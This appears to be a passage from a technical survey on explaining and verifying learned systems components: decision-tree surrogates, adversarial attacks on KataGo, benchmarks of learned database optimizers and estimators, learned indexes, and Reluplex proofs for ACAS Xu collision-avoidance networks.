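Shah's *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) tries to build this kind of causal test into the explanation. Shah warns that an explanation can look correct even when the concept it names was neither necessary nor sufficient for the output. The method borrows mediation analysis, which medical researchers and economists use to estimate how much of an effect passes through a given intermediate cause. It trains the concept explanations so that irrelevant ones have almost no effect on the output and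 relevant ones are enough to reproduce it, then measures how much of the output each concept accounts for.

### Decision trees as stand-ins

Many heuristics for computer networks and job queues are already nested conditions, so a decision tree is a natural surrogate for a neural network that replaces such a heuristic. Each node of the tree tests a condition, such as whether more than ten seconds of video are waiting to play, and the results lead to a decision. To extract a tree, a program runs the neural network, records each situation and the decision made, and fits a tree to the records. A small early mistake can lead the tree into situations that the neural network never reached, so the program runs the tree, records what the neural network would have decided in the new situations, adds these records to the data and fits the tree again. Finally, it prunes branches that make little difference.

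Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, extracted decision trees from Pensieve, a network that chooses the quality of streamed video, and from a network that schedules data flows. The trees performed within 0.6% of Pensieve and within 2% of the flow scheduler. The Pensieve tree first split on the quality of the previous piece of video, which earlier heuristics had not treated as the main factor.

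While examining Pensieve, Meng and colleagues confirmed an earlier report that it hardly ever chose two of its six quality levels. On a steady link of 3,000 kilobits per second, the best choice was always 2,850, but Pensieve chose it 0.4% of the time and kept switching between 1,850 and 4,300. Counting Pensieve's choices was enough to reveal this fault, which the tree reproduced. The tree was more useful for repairing it. The researchers gave the rarely chosen levels more weight in the data and fitted a new tree, which gave video quality about 1% better on average than the network's. Repairing Pensieve itself would have meant changing its training goal and retraining for hours or days without knowing whether that would work.

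A tree can perform about as well as a network and still make different decisions. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters*, measured both performance and agreement for Decima, a network that decides which piece of a computing job to run next. Their tree used ten quantities from hand-written schedulers, such as the work remaining in a job, and agreed with Decima on 90–92% of choices over a whole test run. If one of Decima's decisions causes trouble, an engineer can't be sure that the tree gives the reason for it, or even that the tree would have made the same choice.

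Hu and colleagues also collected ten cases that Decima handled badly. In one, jobs took 21.6 seconds on average, and further training on the bad cases did not help. The tree started at 18.0 seconds. Retraining it with new examples from a simple hand-written scheduler, which gives every job an equal share, reduced this to 16.7 seconds, about the same as the scheduler itself. On the general workload, the retrained tree was about 1% slower than before.

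These repairs changed the tree but not the network, so operators benefit only if they run the tree instead. They can then read the actual reason for each decision from the tree. The tree also adds less delay than the network. Meng and colleagues found that Pensieve's network added more than nine seconds to the loading of a web page, while the tree added 0.06 seconds. But such trees can be large. Hu and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 endpoints in their full-size tree, although versions with no more than 50 handled most of the bad cases nearly as well. Lipton's objection to long rule lists applies to the larger trees.

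An engineer may still learn a lot from the first few tests in an extracted decision tree. Li, Lan and Papka (2024), in *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling*, trained a supercomputer scheduler with two different rewards, both of which looked reasonable for reducing delays relative to job length. With the first reward, the top of the tree mainly tested how long a job had already waited. The network had learned something close to first come, first served, the rule it was meant to improve on. With the second, the tree mainly tested how long a job would run and favoured short ones, and delays were up to 66% lower. The trees came within 3–5% of the networks' performance. The researchers had chosen the first reward as a bad example, but a real mistake of the same kind would also be visible at the top of the tree.

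Trees have also revealed unintended shortcuts in models that classify network traffic. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that extracts several candidate trees and keeps the one that agrees most with the others, so the explanation depends less on the particular sample. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) applied the tool to four models and found the same questions at the top of every tree, which showed that the models relied on a packet's time-to-live, a counter that each router lowers as it passes the packet on. Nearly all the harmless traffic in the training data had the same value because of how the university's network was laid out. After the researchers dealt with this, new trees showed that the models relied on another technical field. It took a further round before the trees showed no obvious shortcut.

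Jacobs and colleagues point out that finding a single shortcut proves that a model is untrustworthy, but finding none doesn't prove that it is sound. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) continues work on the problem by searching for shortcuts in classifiers of encrypted traffic.

Some researchers now add a language model. In *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (2026), a program extracts rules from a controller that balances a pendulum, and a language model turns them into a paragraph of plain English. One paragraph compares the controller to a "damping-dominated stabilizer". More people can read such a paragraph than a table of rules, but the rules it summarises only approximate the controller, and the language model can introduce further errors.

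### Blind spots in Go programs

All of these methods start from a concept someone already has in mind or from recorded situations. A fault outside both can stay hidden, as one did in KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo combines a neural network with search and plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network while searching, but could not see its weights.

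The first attacker won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues stopped this with a hand-written rule that forbids KataGo to pass when passing could still change the result. The patched version was about as strong as the original, and the trick never worked against it.

They then trained a new attacker against the patched version, and it found a different attack. It let KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones in a ring, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late. This attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet it lost to human amateurs. It still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Expert players learned to use the attack themselves, and it also worked on other Go programs.

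KataGo's strength tests had not revealed this weakness. A program can win nearly all its games against strong opponents and still have such a weakness if those opponents never create the right position. Stockfish's Fishtest has the same limitation. A deliberate search for bad inputs exposed the weakness, much as MetaOpt did for Microsoft's traffic heuristic. Microsoft's engineers could then change a condition in their rule, but KataGo's network has no line of code about rings of stones to change.

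KataGo's developer tried to fix the fault through training. From December 2022, a small share of the games KataGo played against itself, at first 0.08%, started from hand-made positions containing such rings. The original attacker stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports on new attackers trained against the repaired versions. One won 65% of games against the late-2023 network. The developer added more examples, and another attacker won 56% against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. A third used a new attack, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then couldn't recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo searched less but was still superhuman.

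Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other. The final KataGo beat all the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for KataGo, beat it in 81% of games at a moderate level of search, again with a ring. To a human, the new rings looked much like the old ones and were no harder to defend against. The training had taught KataGo to handle particular versions of the attack, but not the general idea, which people can explain to a beginner.

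The repairs helped somewhat, since attackers needed more training to beat KataGo when it searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues then replaced the network with a transformer, in case the old design was at fault, but ring attacks also beat it. They now suspect self-play training, because it gives a program little incentive to explore positions that both copies of it misjudge.

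## Benchmark tests of learned components in databases

Errors in a database's estimates are easier to find than weaknesses in a Go program, which can stay hidden until someone finds the right position. Anyone can run a query and check the estimate against the number of rows returned, so researchers have been able to compare learned database components with hand-written ones on shared sets of data and queries.

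### How a database plans a query

A query describes the rows a user wants but not how to find them. A part of the database called the query optimizer produces a plan for that. If the query combines several tables, the optimizer chooses which two to join first, how to match their rows, and whether to read a table from start to finish or look up rows through an index. Every valid plan returns the same rows, so the choice is advisory, but it can greatly affect speed. Heinrich, Luthra and colleagues (2025), in *How Good are Learned Cost Models, Really?*, timed all 120 ways of ordering the joins in a query over four tables. The fastest took 2.20 seconds and the slowest took 11.17.

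The optimizer can't run every plan before choosing one, so it predicts how much work each would take. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, computes a weighted sum of the disk pages a plan would read and the data it would process in memory. Both depend on how many rows each step produces, and the optimizer's estimate of that number is called a cardinality estimate. If the estimate is ten rows and the actual number is a million, the optimizer may have chosen a method that works well only for ten.

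The usual hand-written method relies on histograms, which record how many rows fall into each range of a column's values. For a query with conditions on two columns, the database assumes that the columns are independent and multiplies the fractions of rows that meet each condition. Suppose a table lists 100,000 customers, of whom 5% are aged 20 to 30 and 2% live in Leiden. The database estimates that 0.05 × 0.02 × 100,000 = 100 customers meet both conditions. The true number is 600, because Leiden is a university town with many residents in that age range.

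An administrator investigating the slow query can find this error in a few minutes. PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN command prints the plan with its estimated cost and number of rows, and running the query gives the actual number of rows. The administrator then tests each condition alone. The estimates of 5,000 and 2,000 are both right, so the error must come from the multiplication. Some databases can store statistics on two columns together, which would correct this estimate without changing those for other columns.

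### More accurate estimates, at a price

The hand-written estimates are easy to check but can be far off. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Ready For Learned Cardinality Estimation?*, compared five learned estimators with nine traditional ones, including those of PostgreSQL, MySQL and a commercial database. They ran 10,000 test queries on each of four real tables, which had between 49,000 and 11.6 million rows. They measured error with the q-error, which is the larger of the estimate and the true count, divided by the smaller, so the Leiden estimate has a q-error of 6.

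On the largest table, which holds vehicle records, PostgreSQL's median error was a factor of 1.19, but one query in a hundred was off by a factor of 3,255 or more, and the worst by about 100,000. The best learned estimator, a neural network called Naru, had a median of 1.01, a 99th percentile of 1.35 and a maximum of 16. On the four tables, the best database system's largest error was between 28 and 1,758 times the best learned method's.

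The databases collected their statistics in seconds, while most learned estimators needed minutes or hours of training. Naru took more than four hours on the vehicle records, even with a graphics processor. Engineers also had to find suitable training settings, and a bad choice could make the same method's largest error up to 100,000 times larger.

Slow training matters most when the data changes. Wang and colleagues added 20% new rows to each table, with different relationships between the columns, and sent queries while the estimators were updating. If an update takes 75 minutes and new data arrives every 100 minutes, the old model answers three quarters of the queries. Several learned estimators could not keep up with frequent changes. In one test on the vehicle records, the learned estimator DeepDB updated quickly but did not capture the new relationships, and its error was about 100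 times that of the commercial database.

### Logical rules that the estimators broke

Wang and colleagues also found estimates that could not be right for any data. When they narrowed a condition's range from 320–800 to 340–740, one model's estimate rose by 60.8%. They wrote down five rules any estimator should follow and checked the learned estimators against them.

| Rule | What it requires | Learned estimators that broke it |
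|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Narrowing a condition never raises the estimate | Naru, MSCN, LW-XGB, LW-NN |
| Consistency | Estimates for the parts of a range add up to the estimate for the whole | Naru, MSCN, LW-XGB, LW-NN |
| Stability | The same query always gets the same estimate | Naru |
| Fidelity-A | A condition that covers every value matches all rows | MSCN, LW-XGB, LW-NN |
| Fidelity-B | An impossible condition, such as at least 100 and at most 10, matches no rows | MSCN, LW-XGB, LW-NN |

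If a learned estimator predicts 5,000 customers aged 20 to 30 but only 4,000 aged 20 to 40, at least one estimate must be wrong, because everyone in the first group is also in the second. This error can be detected without running a query. By the consistency rule, the estimates imply −1,000 customers aged 31 to 40. A histogram can't produce this error because it estimates the wider range by adding more counts, which are never negative.

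The error can also lead to a bad plan. Suppose the optimizer uses an index when it expects fewer than 4,500 rows and otherwise reads the whole table, and that 16,000 customers are actually aged 20 to 40. It reads the table for the narrower range but makes 16,000 separate index lookups for the wider one, which may take much longer than reading the table. An administrator can see from the plan that the estimate was too low, but has no histogram count to correct.

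A programmer can easily prevent some violations with ordinary code, such as a check that returns zero for an impossible condition. Monotonicity is harder to enforce this way because it concerns pairs of queries, and the database usually receives only one of them. Naru broke the stability rule because it uses random sampling. Over 2,000 runs of a query that matched 1,036 rows, its estimates ranged from 0 to 5,992.

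DeepDB followed all five rules. It is also a learned model, but it is built from small histograms and combines them only by addition and multiplication. However, its largest error on the vehicle records was about 5,000, compared with 16 for Naru.

Wang and colleagues expected the opaque estimators to cause trouble in production, though they were reasoning from how the models work rather than reporting on a deployed system. A mistake in the code that selects the training settings may go unnoticed because the model can still train and pass every test. If a customer reports a bad estimate, the developer can't tell whether it comes from a bug, the training data or the model's ordinary inaccuracy. With Naru, the developer may not even be able to reproduce the estimate. A vendor that installs a more accurate model can't explain to users which kinds of query the upgrade will affect. The Linux scheduler's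 maintainers had the same problem with their rewrite, but they could at least read the changed code.

### Training a model to follow the rules

Researchers have since tried to train the models to follow these rules. *Adding Domain Knowledge to Query-Driven Learned Databases* (2023) adds terms to the loss function that penalise illogical estimates. One of its rules is that a join on a primary key, a column that uniquely identifies each row, should not change the number of results.

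Yi, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *MonoM*, applied the same idea to monotonicity. They generated pairs of queries that differed only in the width of one range, and penalised MSCN during training when it put a pair in the wrong order. On 90,028 test pairs, the share in the right order rose from 90.4% to about 92%, which left roughly 7,000 pairs in the wrong order. Making the penalty ten or a hundred times stronger hardly helped. A mild penalty also made the estimates more accurate, lowering the median q-error from 5.1 to 4.5, perhaps because it kept the model from fitting its training queries too closely.

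A developer who gets a strange estimate from this model has to consider that it may be illogical. With DeepDB, the developer can exclude that possibility because the model's structure makes the rules hold whatever it learns.

### How averages hide slow queries

Some learned components choose the query plan itself, not just the estimates used to choose it. Tests of these optimizers usually report the total time for a set of queries, which can hide queries that became slower. Suppose 100 queries take 10 seconds each, and with a new optimizer 90 of them take 7 seconds and 10 take 25. The total falls by 12%, from 1,000 seconds to 880, and the median falls by 30%, even though ten queries take two and a half times as long as before.

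*RELOAD* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compared learned optimizers with PostgreSQL's own on the Join Order Benchmark (JOB), a set of 113 queries about films. It counted a regression on a query when the learned optimizer never matched PostgreSQL's time during training, or beat it at first and later fell behind, allowing for normal variation between runs. Balsa, an optimizer that learns by running plans and timing them, regressed on 16 of the 26 test queries.

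Balsa measures a plan's running time only after the whole plan has run, so it is hard to learn which join was responsible. RELOAD therefore also stores partial plans, and trains more often on recent ones and on those whose times the model predicted badly. It also starts from weights trained on groups of similar queries, which speeds up learning. With these changes, the number of regressions fell from 16 to 9. The test queries took 64% of PostgreSQL's total time, although about a third of them still counted as regressions. Because RELOAD changes only the training, it has no separate check that could reject a bad plan before the database runs it.

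### Accurate predictions and slower plans

A learned model can also be more accurate than the hand-written formula and still choose slower plans. Heinrich and colleagues compared seven learned cost models, which predict how long a plan will take, with PostgreSQL's cost formula. The learned models had lower median errors. They then generated every possible join order for 70 queries and used each model to pick the plan it predicted to be fastest. The plans chosen by PostgreSQL's formula took 518 seconds in total. Those chosen by the learned models took between 530 and 830 seconds, and the best possible choices would have taken 446 seconds.

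Accuracy tests usually cover one plan per query, but an optimizer has to rank many plans for the same query. In the four-table example, the model MSCN was typically off by a factor of only 2.23, but it predicted the same time for all 120 join orders because its inputs don't depend on join order. Those inputs are the text of the query and a record of which sampled rows meet the query's conditions.

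The training data was also biased. It came from plans that a traditional optimizer had already selected, so the models had few bad plans to learn from. Nested-loop joins, which compare each row of one table with rows of another, can be very slow on large tables. The researchers also stopped any training query after 30 seconds, which removed many of these slow joins from the data and made nested loops look better than they were.

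Heinrich and colleagues could locate the weakness in the hand-written optimizer much more precisely than in the learned models. When they gave PostgreSQL's cost formula the true row counts instead of its estimates, its plans came within about 1% of the best possible time, so most of the fault lay in the row estimates and the cost formula was sound. The same change only slightly helped Zero-Shot, the learned model with the best plans in the first test. An engineer can replace one part of the hand-written optimizer and measure the effect, but can't separate what a network has learned about row counts from what it has learned about costs. *JOB-Complex* (2025) has since set up a similar comparison on harder queries.

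Full learned optimizers did better in some independent tests. *LQO Evaluation*, from the Greek research group DARELab, compared seven of them with PostgreSQL on eight benchmarks. The fastest ran JOB up to 2.11 times as fast as PostgreSQL, but the gains were small or absent on two standard business benchmarks. Execution times for Neo, which builds complete plans, varied by up to 104 seconds across repeated tests. Optimizers that only adjust PostgreSQL's planning were much more consistent, because they produced the same adjustments each time.

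### Filters that reject risky plans

Another approach is to leave the learned optimizer unchanged and check its choices. *Eraser* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a two-stage filter. The first stage looks for plans with features absent from training, such as an unfamiliar join or condition. It runs a small number of generated queries to find regions where the optimizer predicts such plans badly, and discards any candidate that falls into one of them. The second stage groups the remaining plans and measures how reliable the predictions have been for each group. PostgreSQL's own plan always remains a candidate.

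Weng and colleagues tested the Eraser filter on Lero, a learned optimizer that compares plans in pairs. When Lero had trained on only a quarter of the available film queries, the average test query took 7.8 seconds without Eraser and 4.2 seconds with it. Eraser's two stages together removed 96% of the time lost to regressions, while neither alone removed more than 68%.

With all the training data, however, Eraser kept every plan that took more than twice as long as PostgreSQL's, because it is designed to maximize the total seconds gained on faster queries minus the seconds lost on slower ones. In the tests, a second gained counted 0.8 times as much as a second lost. Suppose that, in the earlier example, three of the ten slow plans fall into the same group as twenty of the fast ones. Rejecting the whole group would avoid 3 × 15 = 45 seconds of delay but give up 20 × 3 = 60 seconds of savings,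 which count as 48. Keeping the group therefore scores better, and three users still wait 25 seconds instead of 10. An operator who cares more about the slowest queries can change the weight, but will lose more of the gains.

*DataSwift*, a preliminary paper by Lone for a 2025 workshop, proposes an optimizer that chooses among hints, which are instructions that limit or change how PostgreSQL plans a query. The optimizer records which hints worked for similar queries, and it can always choose to use no hint. In a test of 137 queries, only one had a major regression, which Lone defines as taking at least 1.2 times as long and at least five seconds longer. A query that slowed from 1 second to 5.9 seconds would not count. DataSwift was about 1.4 times as fast as PostgreSQL on the slowest 5% of queries and slightly slower at the median.

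Filters can also use statistical bounds. *Conformal Prediction for Verifiable Learned Query Optimization* (Liu, Giridhara and Sabek, 2025) calculates upper limits on how long a learned optimizer's plans should take, then detects and handles plans that exceed them.

### When the data changes

Benchmarks allow fair comparisons because different teams can run the same queries on the same data. But fixed queries and data miss much of what happens in a working database, where users add rows and ask new kinds of questions. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to include such changes in *NeurBench*. They trained a generative model on yearly copies of a film database and used it to produce new data that differed from the original by a chosen amount, from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). To check the method, they tested learned optimizers on generated and real data for 2017, and the optimizers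 slowed down in similar ways on both.

Zhao and colleagues trained three optimizers on the original data and tested them on the changed versions. All three got slower as the data changed more. Lero's score for how often it ranked the best plan in its top three fell from 0.646 to 0.389 at a change of 0.5. Balsa, which replaces PostgreSQL's planner, varied more from query to query than Bao, which keeps the planner and gives it hints.

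For one query, Bao disabled index scans in PostgreSQL on the original data. After the data changed, it disabled nested-loop joins instead, and the join order stayed close to PostgreSQL's own. Balsa produced the same plan before and after the change. An administrator can read Bao's hint, run the query without it and compare the times, though the hint doesn't show why the model chose it. Balsa's learned model produces the entire plan, so the administrator has no single instruction to remove.

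NeurBench bases its generated data on past changes, so it can't show how an optimizer will cope with a new application or a sudden change in users' queries. *Query Optimization in the Wild* (2025) describes industry as still hesitant to deploy learned query optimization, although Google BigQuery uses records of earlier runs to plan new ones, and Microsoft and Alibaba have reported on their own systems. One method already in production makes only small changes to the hand-written estimator. When estimated and actual row counts differ as queries run, it adjusts the estimator's assumptions, such as whether to treat columns as fully independent.

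## Mathematical proofs about learned components

Benchmarks cover only the queries someone chose to run, so researchers have also tried to prove that learned components behave correctly on all inputs within stated limits. Such proofs are usually hard for neural networks, but for one database component, the learned index, a few lines of ordinary code are enough to guarantee correct behavior.

### The learned index

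A database uses an index to find records. The usual kind, a B-tree, is a tree of sorted keys that leads to a small block of records, which the database then searches. In effect, the tree predicts a record's position with a known maximum error. According to *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (2020), a B-tree holding every nth key is off by at most n − 1 positions. *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (Kraska, Beutel and colleagues, 2017) proposed replacing the tree with a model that predicts the position from the key.

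The model predicts a record's position from its key. In a table of eight records, for example, it might divide the key by ten and round down. After training, a program runs the model on every stored key and records the largest error. To find a record, the database searches that many positions on either side of the model's prediction.

| Key | 5 | 12 | 20 | 24 | 27 | 50 | 63 | 71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
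| Actual position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Predicted position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model's largest error is 2 positions. For key 27 it predicts position 2, so the database searches positions 0 to 4 and finds the record at 4. The search can't miss any of the eight records, because the program has checked the model's prediction for every key. This would be true even if the model were a neural network that nobody understood, and a model with larger errors would only make the search longer.

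The guarantee fails when the data changes. If someone inserts a record with key 22, it goes into position 3 and every later record moves up by one. Key 27 is now at position 5, but the model still predicts 2 and the search still stops at 4, so the database would report that no record with key 27 exists.

An insertion moves an old record by at most one position, so one repair is to add 1 to the recorded error after each insertion and also measure the new key's error. The search then always succeeds, but after 10,000 insertions it covers 20,000 more positions, so the model eventually needs retraining. B-trees also need reorganising as data arrives, but the work required for each insertion has a fixed limit.

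The recorded error covers only stored keys, so searches for absent keys need more care. For example, a user may ask for the first key at or above 25 when 25 itself is not stored. Kraska and colleagues showed that such a search can return the wrong place if the model's prediction sometimes falls as the key rises. They suggested widening the search whenever the result lies at the edge of the range. Because the records are in order, the database can also ignore the error limit and search outward from the prediction until it has passed the key. A wrong prediction then slows the search but cannot make its result wrong.

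On 200 million web-server log entries, the fastest B-tree took 260 nanoseconds per search and 13 megabytes of memory. A learned index took 144 nanoseconds and 1.5 megabytes. Engineers can also set an error limit and have a B-tree replace any part of the model that exceeds it.

Later designs start with a limit on the error. In the PGM-index, described in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), an engineer chooses the allowed error ε, and a program covers the n keys with as few straight-line segments as possible, never more than n/(2ε). For 100 million keys and an error of 64, that is at most 781,250 segments. Another design, ALEX, leaves gaps in the array for new records. *Towards Establishing Guaranteed Error for Learned Database Operations* (2024) proves that to guarantee a maximum error, the model must get larger, and so take more memory, as the data grows or the allowed error shrinks.

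### From alerting rules to 45 networks

A program can test an index model on every stored key because there are finitely many, but it cannot test a model on every possible aircraft distance and heading because these can take any value in a range.

Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote its alerting logic by hand, using thresholds such as the number of seconds until the two aircraft meet. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers instead describe how aircraft move and how bad each outcome would be, and a program computes a table of the best actions.

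Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, demonstrated the calculation on two simplified systems modelled on ACAS X, because parts of the real one were not public. Their vertical system describes an encounter by the difference in altitude, the two climb rates, the seconds left until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the previous instruction to the pilot. Dividing these quantities into steps gives 36.4 million states. For each action a in each state s, the program computes a score:

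Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward, with penalties for near collisions, alerts and reversals of an earlier instruction. T is the probability that the encounter will be in state s′ one second later, and the maximum is the best score available from there. The factor γ makes later rewards count for less so that the scores converge. The program started with every score at zero and applied the formula repeatedly until the scores converged, which took a few minutes.

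Engineers can read the rewards and probabilities, but no line of code gives the reason for a particular entry in the table. Some readability was therefore lost before anyone trained a network. The table is still finite, so a program can go through every entry.

The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, recommends turns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex* that its table needed more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, and together they took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous instruction and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It uses the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds to score five options: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system recommends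 the option with the lowest score.

The network is a deciding component because no other code checks that the turn it recommends is safe, although aviation engineers call its outputs advisories. The 45 networks were an early prototype. Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still err in encounters that fell between the simulated ones.

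### Proof by splitting cases

Each hidden unit in these networks adds up weighted inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The function is a straight line on either side of 0, so a verifier can treat the two sides as separate cases.

Suppose a tiny network computes y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), where x is between −1 and 1, and y must never exceed 1.5. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, carries ranges through the calculation. The sum x + 1 is between 0 and 2, and so is its ReLU, while ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1. The lower bound on y is therefore 0 − 1 = −1 and the upper bound is 2 − 0 = 2, so the method can't prove that y stays within the limit. The range is too wide because the method treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same x. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 in the first term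 and 0 or less in the second.

The verifier can get a better answer by splitting the problem at x = 0:

- If x is between −1 and 0, the second ReLU is 0 and the first is x + 1. So y = x + 1, which is between 0 and 1.
- If x is between 0 and 1, both inputs are positive or zero. So y = (x + 1) − x = 1.

In both cases y is between 0 and 1. The requirement holds for every x in the range, although there are infinitely many.

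Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Their program, Reluplex, avoids splitting most ReLUs into separate cases in practice. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear constraints. Like the solver that Goel and colleagues used on the Linux load balancer, it searches for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. During the search, it allows some ReLUs to have outputs that don't match their inputs, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. Often, after it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds it had derived determined which case applied to each of the others.

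### What Reluplex found

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. The table lists seven of them.

| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
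| 3 and 4. If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never answers "clear of conflict" (two situations) | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| 5. If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network answers "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| 7. If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | Timed out | – |
| 8. If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the network repeats it or answers "clear of conflict" | Counterexample for 1 network | 11 hours |

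The other three properties each concerned one network, and Reluplex proved them all, though one took 50 hours. On eight simpler test problems, with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less, while the best general-purpose solver solved three.

The counterexample to property 8 was an exact situation in which the network disagreed with the table it was meant to imitate. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy. The counterexample locates the fault as precisely as the printout of Stockfish's old terms, but it doesn't identify which weights to change. The engineers planned to retrain the network. Retraining produces new weights, so someone has to rerun every earlier proof about that network.

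### Following a whole encounter

None of the ten properties rules out a collision. A network could always turn right when an aircraft approaches from the left and still turn too late. Julian and Kochenderfer called such properties sanity checks and set out to prove that no encounter could end in a near collision, which they defined as separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

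They divided the possible situations into small cells. For each cell, a verifier listed every advisory that the network could give anywhere inside it. A second program marked every cell the aircraft could reach one second later under any of those advisories and any acceleration the assumptions allowed. It then repeated the calculation from the marked cells. If the set of marked cells stops changing and contains no near collision, none is possible under the assumptions, however long the encounter lasts.

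The proof for the vertical system needed 653,600 cells and 52.5 million verifier queries, which took 5.5 hours of processor time. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that the aircraft would be at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lost horizontal separation. When they let pilots deviate further from the expected acceleration, the guaranteed separation fell to 101 feet at a deviation of 5 feet per second squared, and at 6 they could no longer prove safety. The method overestimates where the aircraft can go, so the failure to prove safety doesn't show that a collision could happen.

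The networks took up 103 kilobytes, compared with 1.22 gigabytes for the table, and gave the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time. Simulations alone would leave an engineer unsure whether any of the other 5.1% were dangerous. The proof removes that doubt because it covers every advisory the networks give, including those that differ from the table's.

The method also showed that near collisions were possible if pilots could take up to three seconds to respond. For example, another aircraft might be slightly above and the network might advise a descent while the pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb. The pilot then climbs past the other aircraft, the network reverses its advice, and the pilot responds late again. Julian and Kochenderfer added a fixed rule that prevents a second reversal, and could then prove the system safe with the delay, without retraining the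 networks.

Turns were harder to analyse. Verifying the horizontal system took 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time, even with both aircraft at constant speeds. The proof guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet, but it failed when turn rates varied even slightly from the expected rates. For networks trained on a table with a lower penalty for alerting, the proof held with a variation of 0.2 degrees per second, but those networks alerted more often. When the other aircraft was as fast as the one carrying the system, Julian and Kochenderfer could not verify safety at all.

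Within its assumptions, the vertical system is better verified than a table or set of rules tested only in simulation. Its verification also compares well with that of the Linux load balancer, because the aircraft verifier works from the network's actual weights rather than a separate description of the code.

A table would allow the same kind of analysis, however. Katz and colleagues cite earlier work that looked for situations in which a table-based ACAS X controller could not cause a collision. The network has a proof because people did not trust it without one.

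### What the proofs leave out

A proof covers only the property someone wrote down. In 35 networks, Reluplex found situations in which "clear of conflict" had the worst score although the other aircraft was far away and slow. On review, this was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so the engineers had not needed that property. Leaving out a property they do need is harder to notice because it produces no counterexample.

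For many learned components, nobody can state the important property mathematically. A collision is easy to define by distance, but no formula specifies which arrangements of pixels show a stop sign. Verifiers of image networks therefore usually prove that small changes to a given picture don't change the network's answer. If that answer was wrong, the proof shows only that the network gives the same wrong answer for slightly changed versions of the picture.

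The aircraft proofs also assume that the network receives correct measurements. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed position errors of up to 5% of the distance, the verifier took about a hundred times as long, and they could not prove safety. In many cells, the network might advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, depending on the error.

Most proofs also assume that the network uses exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Suppose a verifier proves that the score for a right turn always beats the score for a left turn by at least 0.00001. If the aircraft's computer adds the terms in a different order and the difference shifts by 0.00002, the aircraft may still turn left. The verifier Reluplex also rounds numbers. It recomputed its equations from the original ones when the accumulated error passed one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this didn't guarantee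 a correct result.

### How large a network can be

Researchers compare verifiers at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for thirteen tools. With a limit of 116 seconds per question, three of them settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, including those on which Reluplex had timed out. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

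The table shows how the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, did on networks of different sizes.

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Learned indexes, row estimators and video-quality controllers | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 | 194 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
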